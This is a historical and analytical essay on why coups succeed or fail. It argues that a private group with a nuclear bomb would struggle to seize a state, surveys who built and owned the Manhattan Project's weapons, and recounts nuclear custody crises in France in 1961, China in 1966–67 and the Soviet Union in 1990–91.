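Generals succeed at coups more often than majors and colonels, even though majors and colonels command the units that do the fighting. If coups were battles, the two groups should do about equally well. Singh argues that generals do better because they have the connections and prestige to convince everyone else that the coup will succeed. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, objects that higher rank may simply bring more force. That is partly true, but most of a general's extra force consists of subordinates, and in a coup nobody can be sure that they will follow orders.

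The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 is strong evidence against the battle view. The plotters had the support of the most senior officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance. According to Singh, Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

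Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they leave out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. In February 1936 junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo and murdered several leading politicians and generals. The army's leaders were divided, and some of the undecided leaned towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if it did not. Most Japanese regarded him as divine, so even the rebels' supporters could not oppose him openly.

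The German plot of July 1944 also depended on what soldiers believed. Both the plotters and their opponents assumed that the troops would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. When the radio announced that he had survived the bomb at his headquarters, even the plot's supporters began to desert it. The plotters kept insisting that the whole army was with them, but nobody could believe them anymore.

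These cases can fit within a broader version of Singh's theory. The emperor's order mattered partly because each officer knew how the others would react to it, and faith in Hitler mattered partly because officers expected their own men to share it. But the cases also show that plotters cannot create whatever expectations they like, because people already have ideas about who has the right to give orders and find it hard to believe a claim that conflicts with them.

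Control of a television station is not enough either. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers seized the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture or kill, addressed the country by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, raises a similar problem with one of Singh's examples. Singh says the plotters in Ghana in 1967 nearly won by controlling information, but they failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

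Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup* describes a recent example from December 2025, in which about a dozen plotters broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and a regional bloc of West African states sent troops. Soldiers who had been waiting to see what would happen probably concluded that the government would survive. Too few of them joined the plotters for the coup to succeed.

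### What a bomb could contribute

A nuclear weapon would be of little use for most of what these plotters had to do. One task was to arrest particular people. When Turkish officers took power in May 1960, they arrested the president and the head of the armed forces in Ankara. They also followed the prime minister by air to another part of the country and arrested him there later that day. Such arrests require people who can find the targets, take them alive and guard them afterwards. A bomb could kill a government's leaders and destroy much of the capital, but dead leaders cannot resign or order the army to stand down. Generals at distant bases and governors in the provinces would still have their staff and troops, and a strong reason to hunt down the attackers.

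Plotters also have to hold places such as ministries, airports and broadcasting centres and keep them working, which takes guards, technicians and clerks. A bomb can deny such a place to the government only by destroying it or making people too afraid to go there, and then the plotters cannot use it either.

The hardest task is to persuade soldiers and officials to obey. In the example above, a private group with a bomb starts without the support of any of the ten commanders. A commander who hears its threat still has to guess what the other nine will do, and he has little reason to expect them to take orders from strangers. Joining the group would not make him much safer, since an explosion would also kill its supporters in the city. The threat could even help the commanders work together against the group. The Harmon committee predicted a similar reaction in 1949, writing that atomic bombing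 would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

Singh's theory does suggest a way a bomb might help. If officers found the threat so frightening that each expected the rest to give in, they might all give in, whatever the group's real strength. This would be most likely if some commanders had already joined the group, because the others would then have a plausible new leadership to follow. But those commanders' troops would do the arresting and guarding, so the event would be a military coup supported by a nuclear threat. No coup in a nuclear-armed state appears to have succeeded through such a threat.

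Finally, the new rulers have to govern. Davidson gave AXRP the example of a military regime in Ghana that took power but became so unpopular across society that it returned the country to more democratic rule. It had all the weapons and still could not make the rest of society cooperate. A bomb would not have helped it collect taxes or keep the power stations running.

Capozza's model helps explain why more terror does not solve the problem. A reputation for savagery can help plotters up to a point, because people are afraid to be on the losing side. Beyond that point officers no longer want to join, because leaders that frightening may later turn on their own supporters. If terror does enough damage, the state is no longer worth taking. A group that destroyed its own capital with a nuclear weapon would come close to that extreme, because it would wreck the central institutions it wanted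 to control.

### Blackmail by a private group

Because a bomb cannot hold a country, a private group would have to use it as a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this possibility in *Thinking about Nuclear Terrorism* (1982) and in his 2005 Nobel lecture. He expected that people who had obtained a bomb would have spent a long time discussing what to do with it, and would probably decide that it was more valuable for influence than for destruction. If their threat worked, they would still have the bomb and would have gained some of the status of a state.

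Schelling explains persuasively why such a group might not explode its weapon, but controlling a government is much harder than influencing it. The group would have to prove that it had the bomb, make its threat believable, check that the government was obeying, and maintain the threat for as long as it wanted to rule.

A group that claims to have a nuclear bomb must prove it, because such threats are easy to fake. In 1970 a 14-year-old boy demanded a million dollars from the city of Orlando, Florida, and included a drawing of a hydrogen bomb that officials could not immediately dismiss. Real evidence is more convincing, but it also helps investigators. In 1979 a worker at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina stole some uranium, which was not enriched enough for a bomb, and sent the manager a sample with a demand for $100,000. The sample proved that he was serious, and the Federal Bureau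 of Investigation arrested him within days. A government can prove it has a weapon by testing one on its own territory, but a group with only one bomb would use it up in the test. Schelling thought such a group could probably prove possession in some other way.

The government must then believe that the group would carry out the threat. A private group has an advantage over a state, because it has no cities to lose in retaliation. But if it wants to rule the country, it is threatening to destroy part of what it wants to rule. If it has only one bomb, using it would also leave the group facing an enraged state with nothing left to bargain with.

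Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat of this kind must also include a believable promise not to carry it out if the victim complies. Such a promise is hard to believe from a group that demands control of the government, because the group would keep the bomb and could always demand more. Ministers who expect further demands have less reason to accept the current one.

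A group with a bomb could easily check whether a government had paid a ransom or released a prisoner, but governing a country involves thousands of decisions every day, most of which the group would not see. Officials could delay, misreport what they had done or obey only in the capital, while the police secretly searched for the weapon. To notice this, the group would need reliable people in the ministries, the barracks and the police, which is most of the organisation it had hoped the bomb would replace.

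The group's threat would also become harder to sustain over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a 2% chance of finding the bomb each week. The chance that it is still hidden is about 35% after a year (0.98^52) and about 12% after two. The group's members would also have to stay loyal and avoid arrest throughout. A kidnapper's threat only has to last until the family pays, but this group's would have to last as long as its rule, unless people came to obey for other reasons.

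### Why concessions are not rule

A private group with a bomb could still gain a great deal. If it hid the weapon in a capital city, the government could not be sure of finding it in time, and trying to evacuate millions of people might cause panic or provoke the group to act. With hundreds of thousands of lives potentially at stake, paying several billion dollars, releasing prisoners or withdrawing troops from a disputed region might seem like small concessions. A president might even resign. The low success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for threats by nuclear states gives limited reassurance, because those states had territory and populations to lose if they carried out their threats.

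A group with several bombs would be in a stronger position. It could explode one in a remote place to prove it had working weapons, and keep threatening to use the rest. It could also leave the existing ministers in office and give them instructions on a few important subjects, rather than try to run the country itself.

When a government gives in to a group's threat, its chain of command remains in place. Soldiers still obey their generals, and the generals still obey the ministers, who have decided to pay or withdraw because the alternative is worse. The ministers can reverse the decision once the threat is gone. If the group ruled the country, soldiers and officials would carry out its orders on any subject, including an order to arrest the ministers. A government that gives up a province has lost something important, but the group has not taken over the state.

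The group could try to turn concessions into rule by demanding that its own members take charge of the army, the police and the treasury. If the government agreed, these members would have official titles, and if they survived long enough, their subordinates might begin to obey them out of habit or ambition as well as fear. Nothing in the history of coups proves this impossible. But from the first day, the new chiefs would depend on officers who knew how they had got their jobs and who could expect rewards for removing them once the bomb was found.

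Turkey's generals had much better prospects when they tried to gain power by threat in March 1971. They threatened to take over unless the prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, resigned. He did, even though, as Hale notes, they had made no preparations for a takeover. The governments that followed were nominally civilian and included members of Demirel's own party. Two years later General Faruk Gürler, one of the commanders behind the demand, tried to become president, and parliament defeated him. An ordinary general election took place that October. Even with an army that was used to obeying them, the generals who had forced out a prime minister could not get parliament to make one of them president.

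## Who built, paid for and owned the first nuclear weapons

Private companies built and ran nearly all the factories for the first atomic bombs, but no private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. The companies worked under contract to the United States Army as part of its wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. The government paid for the factories and owned what they produced.

### Money and people

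The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Gosling writes in the official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), that the Army had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the project's monthly accounts reach that figure only at the end of 1946.

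| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium plants, pilot reactor, town) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plants) | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research | 70 | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

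Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the money went on plants for producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. The physicist Niels Bohr had said that nobody could make a bomb "without turning the whole country into a factory", and when he saw Los Alamos he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done just that. Nearly three quarters of the total seems to have gone on building and equipping the sites, and the rest on running them. Even one bomb therefore cost almost as much as a production system that could make many more.

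The workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Most accounts use this peak figure, but many workers stayed only a few months. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) allows for this turnover and estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Contractors had made some 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though a person who left and came back would count twice. Los Alamos never had more than a few thousand of these workers.

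### What each company had

DuPont, a chemical company that began by making explosives, designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford. It took the job reluctantly. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, its executives told General Groves in November 1942 that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption proved favourable, and that the odds were poor. Groves assured them that President Franklin Roosevelt considered the project vital to the war. Crawford Greenewalt, later the company's president, recalled in an account published by the Nuclear Museum that it then "became a question of patriotic duty".

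The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs, cover any losses or liabilities and keep any patents. DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared hearing the charge again. The government paid the dollar in full soon after Japan's surrender, but auditors asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not yet run its full term, according to a passage from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking*.

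DuPont could have used its expertise to demand a share in atomic policy, since no other company knew as much about running a plant like Hanford. When the first large reactor there started up in September 1944, it shut down within two days because a fission product was absorbing too many neutrons. The project recovered quickly only because DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, over the objections of physicists who thought this too cautious. But in September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement, and it turned down a personal plea from the Secretary of War to stay. It agreed to build new reactors in 1950 only after asking for a letter from President Truman confirming that they mattered to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont again took a dollar and gave up the patents.

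Other companies accepted ordinary fees. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm that built the Y-12 electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, was due $2.9 million under an interim agreement, according to a history of the site (Y-12, 2012). That was less than 1% of the estimated construction cost of $346 million.

Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, ran Y-12. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran a second uranium plant, K-25, which separated the two forms of uranium by pumping a gas through fine barriers. Neither plant produced the uranium for a bomb by itself during the war. In 1945 the Army sent partly enriched uranium from K-25 and a smaller plant to Y-12, which finished enriching it. Y-12 contained equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric, Allis-Chalmers and Chapman Valve. The finished uranium and plutonium went to Los Alamos, which the University of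 California managed on an Army site, and an Army Air Forces unit dropped the bombs.

The government also supplied things that no contractor could have bought. It acquired about 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge. At Hanford it used its war powers to take land from the about 1,500 people living there, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver for the windings of Y-12's magnets. A contractor that left the project would have given up the land, the buildings and the silver, and had no other customer for its skills.

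Under a policy called compartmentalisation, most employees knew only what their own task required. William Wilcox, a chemist at Tennessee Eastman, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) that he worked with uranium but could refer to it only by a codename, under threat of imprisonment. Many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. A few executives knew much more. On 1 June 1945 senior men from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising on the bomb. The companies gave advice, and the discussion helped convince the committee that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind, but the government made the decisions.

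### The scientists

The scientists were in some ways more plausible candidates than the companies to take the bomb for themselves, because several understood the whole weapon and had strong opinions about its use. Some also handled its plutonium core, which an army car carried to the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and Los Alamos staff assembled in a ranch house. But they were working on an Army test range, and there is no sign that any of them thought of keeping the bomb.

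Some scientists had a legal claim to the ideas behind the bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had patented the nuclear chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s and also held American patent rights. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* describes how Groves made him choose between signing over his rights and leaving the project. Szilard signed because he thought he could do little from outside. One purpose of the government's patent programme was to stop scientists and contractors from using their inventions to influence policy. According to the Manhattan District's *General Patents*, a presidential directive had ordered officials to control the project through patents, and all later contracts assigned the rights to the government. By the end of 1946, patent officers had registered about 5,600 inventions.

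Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, argued with the government for years over a process for slowing neutrons that he and his colleagues had patented in Italy. The dispute was about royalties (Turchetti 2006, *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*), and Fermi never asked for a say in how anyone used the process.

Other scientists did want a say in how the bomb was used. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race, which only international control could prevent. The Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May and rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners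 into the area, and the shock of surprise would be lost. Four leading project scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, also advised against a demonstration. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation to use the bomb without warning.

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. He and 69 colleagues signed a petition, dated 17 July, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had learned the detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. The petition went through official channels, which included Groves, who did not want to speed it up. It reached the Secretary of War's office on 1 August, a week after the order to attack had gone out, and Truman probably never saw it.

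The scientists could also have refused to work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when it became clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Almost nobody followed him, and the project continued. If the scientists had stopped work together a year or two earlier, they might have delayed the bomb considerably, but most of them then believed they were racing Hitler to build it.

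The scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945 Truman supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a strong position on a new atomic commission and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected and organised to lobby against it in Washington. The bill stalled, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge. The scientists got their way by persuading elected politicians, and control of the bomb moved from one part of the government to another.

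Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, and several other spies did steal the bomb's design, the most valuable thing a private person could carry away. Gosling dates Fuchs's spying to the years from 1942 to 1949. The spies acted independently of American authority, but by giving the design to the Soviet Union they increased another state's power and gained none themselves. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The stolen information saved time and prevented mistakes, but the Soviet Union still needed factories and, on estimates that Wellerstein cites, about 600,000 people to build the bomb.

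### Government ownership in law

Congress gave the wartime arrangement a permanent legal basis with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. Under the Act, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material in the country, and people outside government could not make atomic weapons or own the plants that produced the material. In section 11, Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material, revoked existing ones, and promised their owners compensation.

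Congress created an unusually broad category of secret information called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons or fissile material unless the commission chose to release it. A document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private person who had never worked for the government. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from public sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

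Over Groves's opposition, the Act left the military without custody (physical possession) of the bombs. It allowed the president to direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) points out that it did not mention who could order their use. Truman first transferred complete bombs in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he gave nine to the air force. The armed forces took custody of most of the stockpile under President Dwight Eisenhower, and in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the commission to hand over the remaining finished weapons. By then engineers were fitting some weapons with coded locks, so that possession alone would not be enough to set one off.

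The US government gradually allowed companies to own nuclear material, but not nuclear weapons. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, electricity companies could build and own reactors with a licence from the commission, but the government still owned the fuel and regulated its use. On 26 August 1964 Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which allowed companies to own "special nuclear material", the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the necessary controls would continue. Congress stated in the Act that the commission kept all its existing powers to regulate the material, and the ban on private weapons stayed in force.

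Companies had been handling weapons-grade material for years before they could own it, and the controls were not always good. In 1965 inspectors found that more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by a small private company called NUMEC. Some had probably stuck to pipes or gone out with the waste, but several American intelligence officials came to believe that Israel had obtained the rest, though nobody has proved it. If they were right, a private company was the weak point in the controls, but the material again ended up with a state.

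### Whether a company could have built one alone

In 1940 a rich company could legally have started its own bomb programme, since no American law forbade it until 1946. The government could have used its wartime powers to seize the plants if it had learned about them. The 1946 ban helps explain why no company tried to build a bomb later, but not why none built the first one.

Money was a bigger obstacle. General Motors, the largest American manufacturer, made a profit of about $200 million in 1941, and the Manhattan Project cost more than nine times that. But the Army paid for several methods at once because it was in a hurry, and a company with more time could have chosen one. The plutonium bomb needed nothing beyond Hanford, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, the other research and the raw materials, which together cost about $664 million, roughly 35% of the project's total.

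This cheaper programme depends partly on hindsight. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work, and in July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its first plutonium design for a much harder one. A company that had funded only the plutonium method might have lost its money. Still, the telephone monopoly AT&T had assets of about $5 billion, so a few American companies could perhaps have raised the sum over several years if their directors and lenders had agreed.

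Uranium was easy to get at first. A private company, Union Minière, owned the world's richest uranium mine, in the Belgian Congo. In 1940 its director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to New York to keep it from the Germans. The Army bought the ore from a Staten Island warehouse in September 1942, and until then another company could have bought it. Uranium became harder to get in 1944, when the American and British governments set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's supply as they could.

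Other supplies would have been harder to find in wartime. Officials decided who received copper, steel and machinery, and one of Groves's first acts was to obtain a higher priority for the project. The project also used a great deal of electricity. Wellerstein cites records found by the physicist Cameron Reed, which suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of all the power generated in the country. Gosling puts the share at one seventh, which Wellerstein thinks is far too high. The lower figure is more believable because it comes from electricity records. A private customer might have been able to buy that much in peacetime, but much of the power near both Oak Ridge and Hanford came from federal dams.

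A secret programme would also have had to stay hidden for years. Most of its half a million workers would not have needed to know its purpose, just as most workers on the Manhattan Project did not. A company could have told them that they were making some new chemical. Hiding the purpose of the plants from the government would have been harder. The Army had official help in keeping its secret, including background checks by the Federal Bureau of Investigation and a wartime censorship office that asked newspapers not to mention atomic research. A company would have had no such help, and in wartime it would have had to explain to officials why it needed so much labour and material.

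Outsiders could detect a secret bomb project even from a lack of published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. A company that hired most of the country's nuclear physicists would have left a similar gap in the journals.

A company starting in 1940 would probably have had to hide its work for longer than the Army did. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The company would have had less experience and less authority than the British government.

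No company is known to have wanted to build a bomb on its own. A bomb had one likely buyer, a poor chance of working and enormous potential liabilities, and DuPont's terms show how much risk a government had to take on before a company would help. The nearest thing to an exception was Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, which in 1941 asked the government for permission to take over research on nuclear power as a source of energy. According to Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, the government decided to keep control and then borrowed the company's research director, Wallace Akers, to run the work.

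Lack of motive therefore stopped the actual companies before money, uranium or secrecy could. A company whose owners wanted a bomb in order to seize power might have found the money, bought the ore before the Army did and ignored the law, but it would still have had to run something on the scale of Hanford for several years without officials finding out what it was for. One suspicious official could have ended the attempt, because the government could have sent in the army before the company had a weapon.

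## Nuclear weapons during coups and political collapse

In most nuclear-armed countries soldiers guard the weapons, and soldiers sometimes rebel. Officers have therefore had chances no company ever had to seize a nuclear weapon. In 1978, most of the countries that seemed likely to build nuclear weapons had a history of coups or coup attempts. The American analyst Lewis Dunn suggested that year, in *Military Politics, Nuclear Proliferation, and the "Nuclear Coup d'Etat"*, that access to the weapons in such countries could become "a sought-after source of power and bargaining leverage".

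*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013) reports that four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons went through a political crisis that affected the security or control of those weapons. The four are France, China, the Soviet Union (and later Russia) and Pakistan. The list of nine leaves out Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it, so four in ten would be a fairer figure.

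### Custody, codes and the always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and never to be used without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. If a country spreads its weapons across many bases and lets officers who lose contact with the capital fire them, it is more likely to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, but more people have a chance to steal a weapon or use it without permission. Keeping the weapons in a few guarded stores, with the codes somewhere else, has the opposite effects. In Feaver's view, governments have tended to lean towards "always".

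Whoever has custody of a nuclear weapon could carry it away. Some governments give custody to a different unit from the one that would fire the weapon, so that rebels would have to win over both. The two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle a weapon alone, guards against one disloyal or unstable individual, but not against a commander whose whole unit follows him. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, stop anyone without authorisation from arming a weapon. In their chapter of the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan point out that even the best of these locks only delay a thief.

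Such safeguards came late. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found American nuclear weapons in Europe protected only by a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, which led to the coded locks. In France, President Charles de Gaulle at first expected his commanders to confirm that an order was genuine by recognising his voice.

### Algiers, April 1961

In the spring of 1961 France had about 480,000 military personnel in Algeria fighting a rebellion for independence. Officers who wanted to keep Algeria French had helped de Gaulle return to power in 1958, and many felt betrayed when he moved towards giving it independence. On 11 April 1961 he spoke publicly of a sovereign Algerian state. Four generals, Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller, then led a revolt. By the morning of 22 April their troops held Algiers, and the generals could count on roughly 25,000 men.

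More than 1,000 kilometres to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, engineers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, code-named Gerboise verte (Green Jerboa). Their original orders allowed the test from 24 April, but the device needed more work and the date had slipped to 1 May. Soon after he learned of the revolt, de Gaulle brought the test forward. Challe, meanwhile, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test and knew him from the air force. According to Yves Rocard, a physicist who helped found the French programme, Challe asked Thiry not to set off "your little bomb" and added, "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

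Thiry gave no clear answer. Some witnesses say that he sided with the rebels for a day, and others that he was stalling. Pressure on him grew on Sunday, when people at the base learned that General Gustave Mentré, who commanded French forces in the Sahara, had joined the revolt. Mentré also wanted the test stopped. Nobody was sure that the troops at the base were loyal either. More than 400 soldiers had come for an exercise alongside the test, and the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert sun because he distrusted them. The civilian engineers urged Thiry to go ahead with the test because they feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris, and that the rising heat would soon make the instruments useless.

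Thiry finally followed the order from Paris. The wind forecast for Monday was bad, so he chose dawn on Tuesday 25 April. One engineer recalled that a guarded convoy set off for the test tower empty, while a colleague drove the device's core there in a small Citroën. The device exploded at 6.05 a.m., amid blowing sand, with a yield of about one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 its designers had expected. The engineer in charge later blamed the low yield on the weather, while a study of the French programme attributed it to unfinished preparations. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours before the explosion.

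Writers disagree about why de Gaulle hurried the test. In the best-known version, which the American strategist Donald Brennan published in 1968, France set off the device to keep it out of the rebels' hands. Jeffrey Lewis notes in *A Nuclear Coup* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that Brennan's account is two pages long and relies largely on one unnamed participant. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins talked to former French officials and concluded that the whole story was false.

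Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on Algiers, thinks de Gaulle wanted to show the army, the public and the rest of the world that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked for de Gaulle's government said much the same in the 1990s. The timing supports this view, because if de Gaulle had feared losing the device, he would probably have ordered its immediate destruction and the planned exercise would probably not have gone ahead. But Tertrais also thinks that Thiry, who was at Reggan, chose his date partly because he was worried that the device would be captured. De Gaulle's wish to show control may therefore explain the decision in Paris, while the fear of capture may help explain the decision at Reggan.

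Tertrais considers the danger smaller than people have often said. The rebels needed their regiments to hold the cities on the coast, and there is no sign that they planned to send any to Reggan. They also could not have used the device as a weapon without redesigning it, because it depended on equipment at the test tower. They might have tried political blackmail or announced that they had the bomb. Pauly and Sagan are more worried, because the fate of the device depended on Thiry and he seriously considered the rebels' request.

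The revolt failed because too few soldiers joined it. On Sunday evening de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to follow officers who had joined the revolt. The test, if it was meant as a message to these soldiers, took place after they had decided whom to obey.

### China, 1966–67

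China tested its first bomb in 1964. Two years later Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, urging students and workers to attack officials he considered disloyal. Much less evidence is available about China than about France, so Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, can often say only what may have happened.

In September 1966 engineers at the Qinghai factory that developed China's nuclear weapons split into rival factions. In October the newly formed missile force, under pressure from radicals to speed up the nuclear programme, fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas of western China. The warhead exploded as planned. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, later wrote that the consequences of an accident would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Some observers thought that nobody in Beijing had authorised the test.

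That winter two people tried to use the nuclear sites for political ends. Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, led radicals from a military institute in Harbin who set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted. Wang Enmao, the army commander in Xinjiang, threatened to take over the test base at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals who were attacking officials like him.

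Of these cases, Wang's threat comes closest to the bargaining Dunn had in mind. What he gained by it is unclear. He already commanded the region's troops, so Beijing had reason to treat him carefully whether or not he mentioned the base, and by the end of 1968 another general had replaced him.

Neither man obtained a warhead. A special storage unit, separate from the missile force, held the stockpile and answered to the commission that ran defence research. The army restored order around the factory by conventional means. In February 1967 soldiers retook a newspaper building in the provincial capital from Red Guards and killed 169 civilians. On 5 March the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, authorised martial law in the province and put the army in charge of the factory. By 17 June the situation was calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb. Army officers later took leading positions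 in most provinces because they commanded troops and because Mao needed them to control the disorder he had started.

In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the army on higher alert, apparently without Mao's approval. Stokes suggests that Mao may have found the prospect of Lin controlling the nuclear weapons particularly disturbing. Lin died in a plane crash two years later, after the two men had fallen out. Around 1969 China also began to move its main warhead store to a remote mountain area in Shaanxi province, possibly as much from fear of a Soviet attack as from fear of unrest. From then until at least 2013, when Stokes was writing, the government kept most warheads there, separate from the missiles. It thus gave more weight to preventing unauthorised or accidental use than the American and Soviet governments did, and accepted that its missiles would take longer to prepare.

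### The Soviet collapse, 1990–92

The clearest attempt by a private group to seize nuclear weapons in any of the four countries took place in Azerbaijan, then a Soviet republic. In January 1990, nationalists from the Popular Front, a loose opposition movement, reportedly attacked a unit near Baku that looked after nuclear weapons for the air defence forces. Nikolai Sokov, a specialist on Soviet nuclear policy, also interviewed a man who said he had been at a nearby airfield when bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons to Russia. A crowd of civilians blocked the runway, and the airmen heard that trucks full of armed men were coming. The bombers' commander had his crew fire a cannon into the concrete, moving the shots gradually closer to the crowd until it scattered, and the aircraft took off.

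Sokov warns that information on these events is sketchy, and the number of separate incidents is unclear. In every account, the attackers got no weapons. They had surprise and numbers, and the government was losing control of the city, but the unit holding the weapons stayed loyal and had been told in advance to dig trenches. Moscow then withdrew its shorter-range nuclear weapons from most of the outlying republics, probably by the spring of 1991.

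That August a group of senior officials tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and had much more success in getting hold of nuclear weapons. The group included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Three people in the Soviet Union had a "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for discussing and authorising a nuclear launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. On 18 August the plotters cut all communications to Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. The next day Yazov had the president's briefcase brought to Moscow, so at some point the plotters had all three. Gorbachev was without his briefcase for about 73 hours.

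According to Sokov, the system treated the president as out of contact and gave the other two terminals fuller powers. The plotters could probably have ordered retaliation if the early-warning system had reported an attack, but it is unclear whether they could have launched first. On the morning of 19 August they put Soviet nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, recalled that ground crews loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, something he had never seen before. Sokov thinks the alert may have been a warning to the United States and its allies not to interfere.

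The volume contains two accounts of how the military commanders responded. Tertrais writes in the introduction that the chiefs of the three strategic services (the rocket forces, air force and navy) decided to cut the plotters out of the nuclear command system. Sokov agrees that these commanders did not support the coup, but says that the order to raise the alert bypassed them. Even the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who opposed the coup most openly among them, could not stop the order. Both accounts could be true if the commanders acted after the first morning, but Tertrais does not say when they decided.

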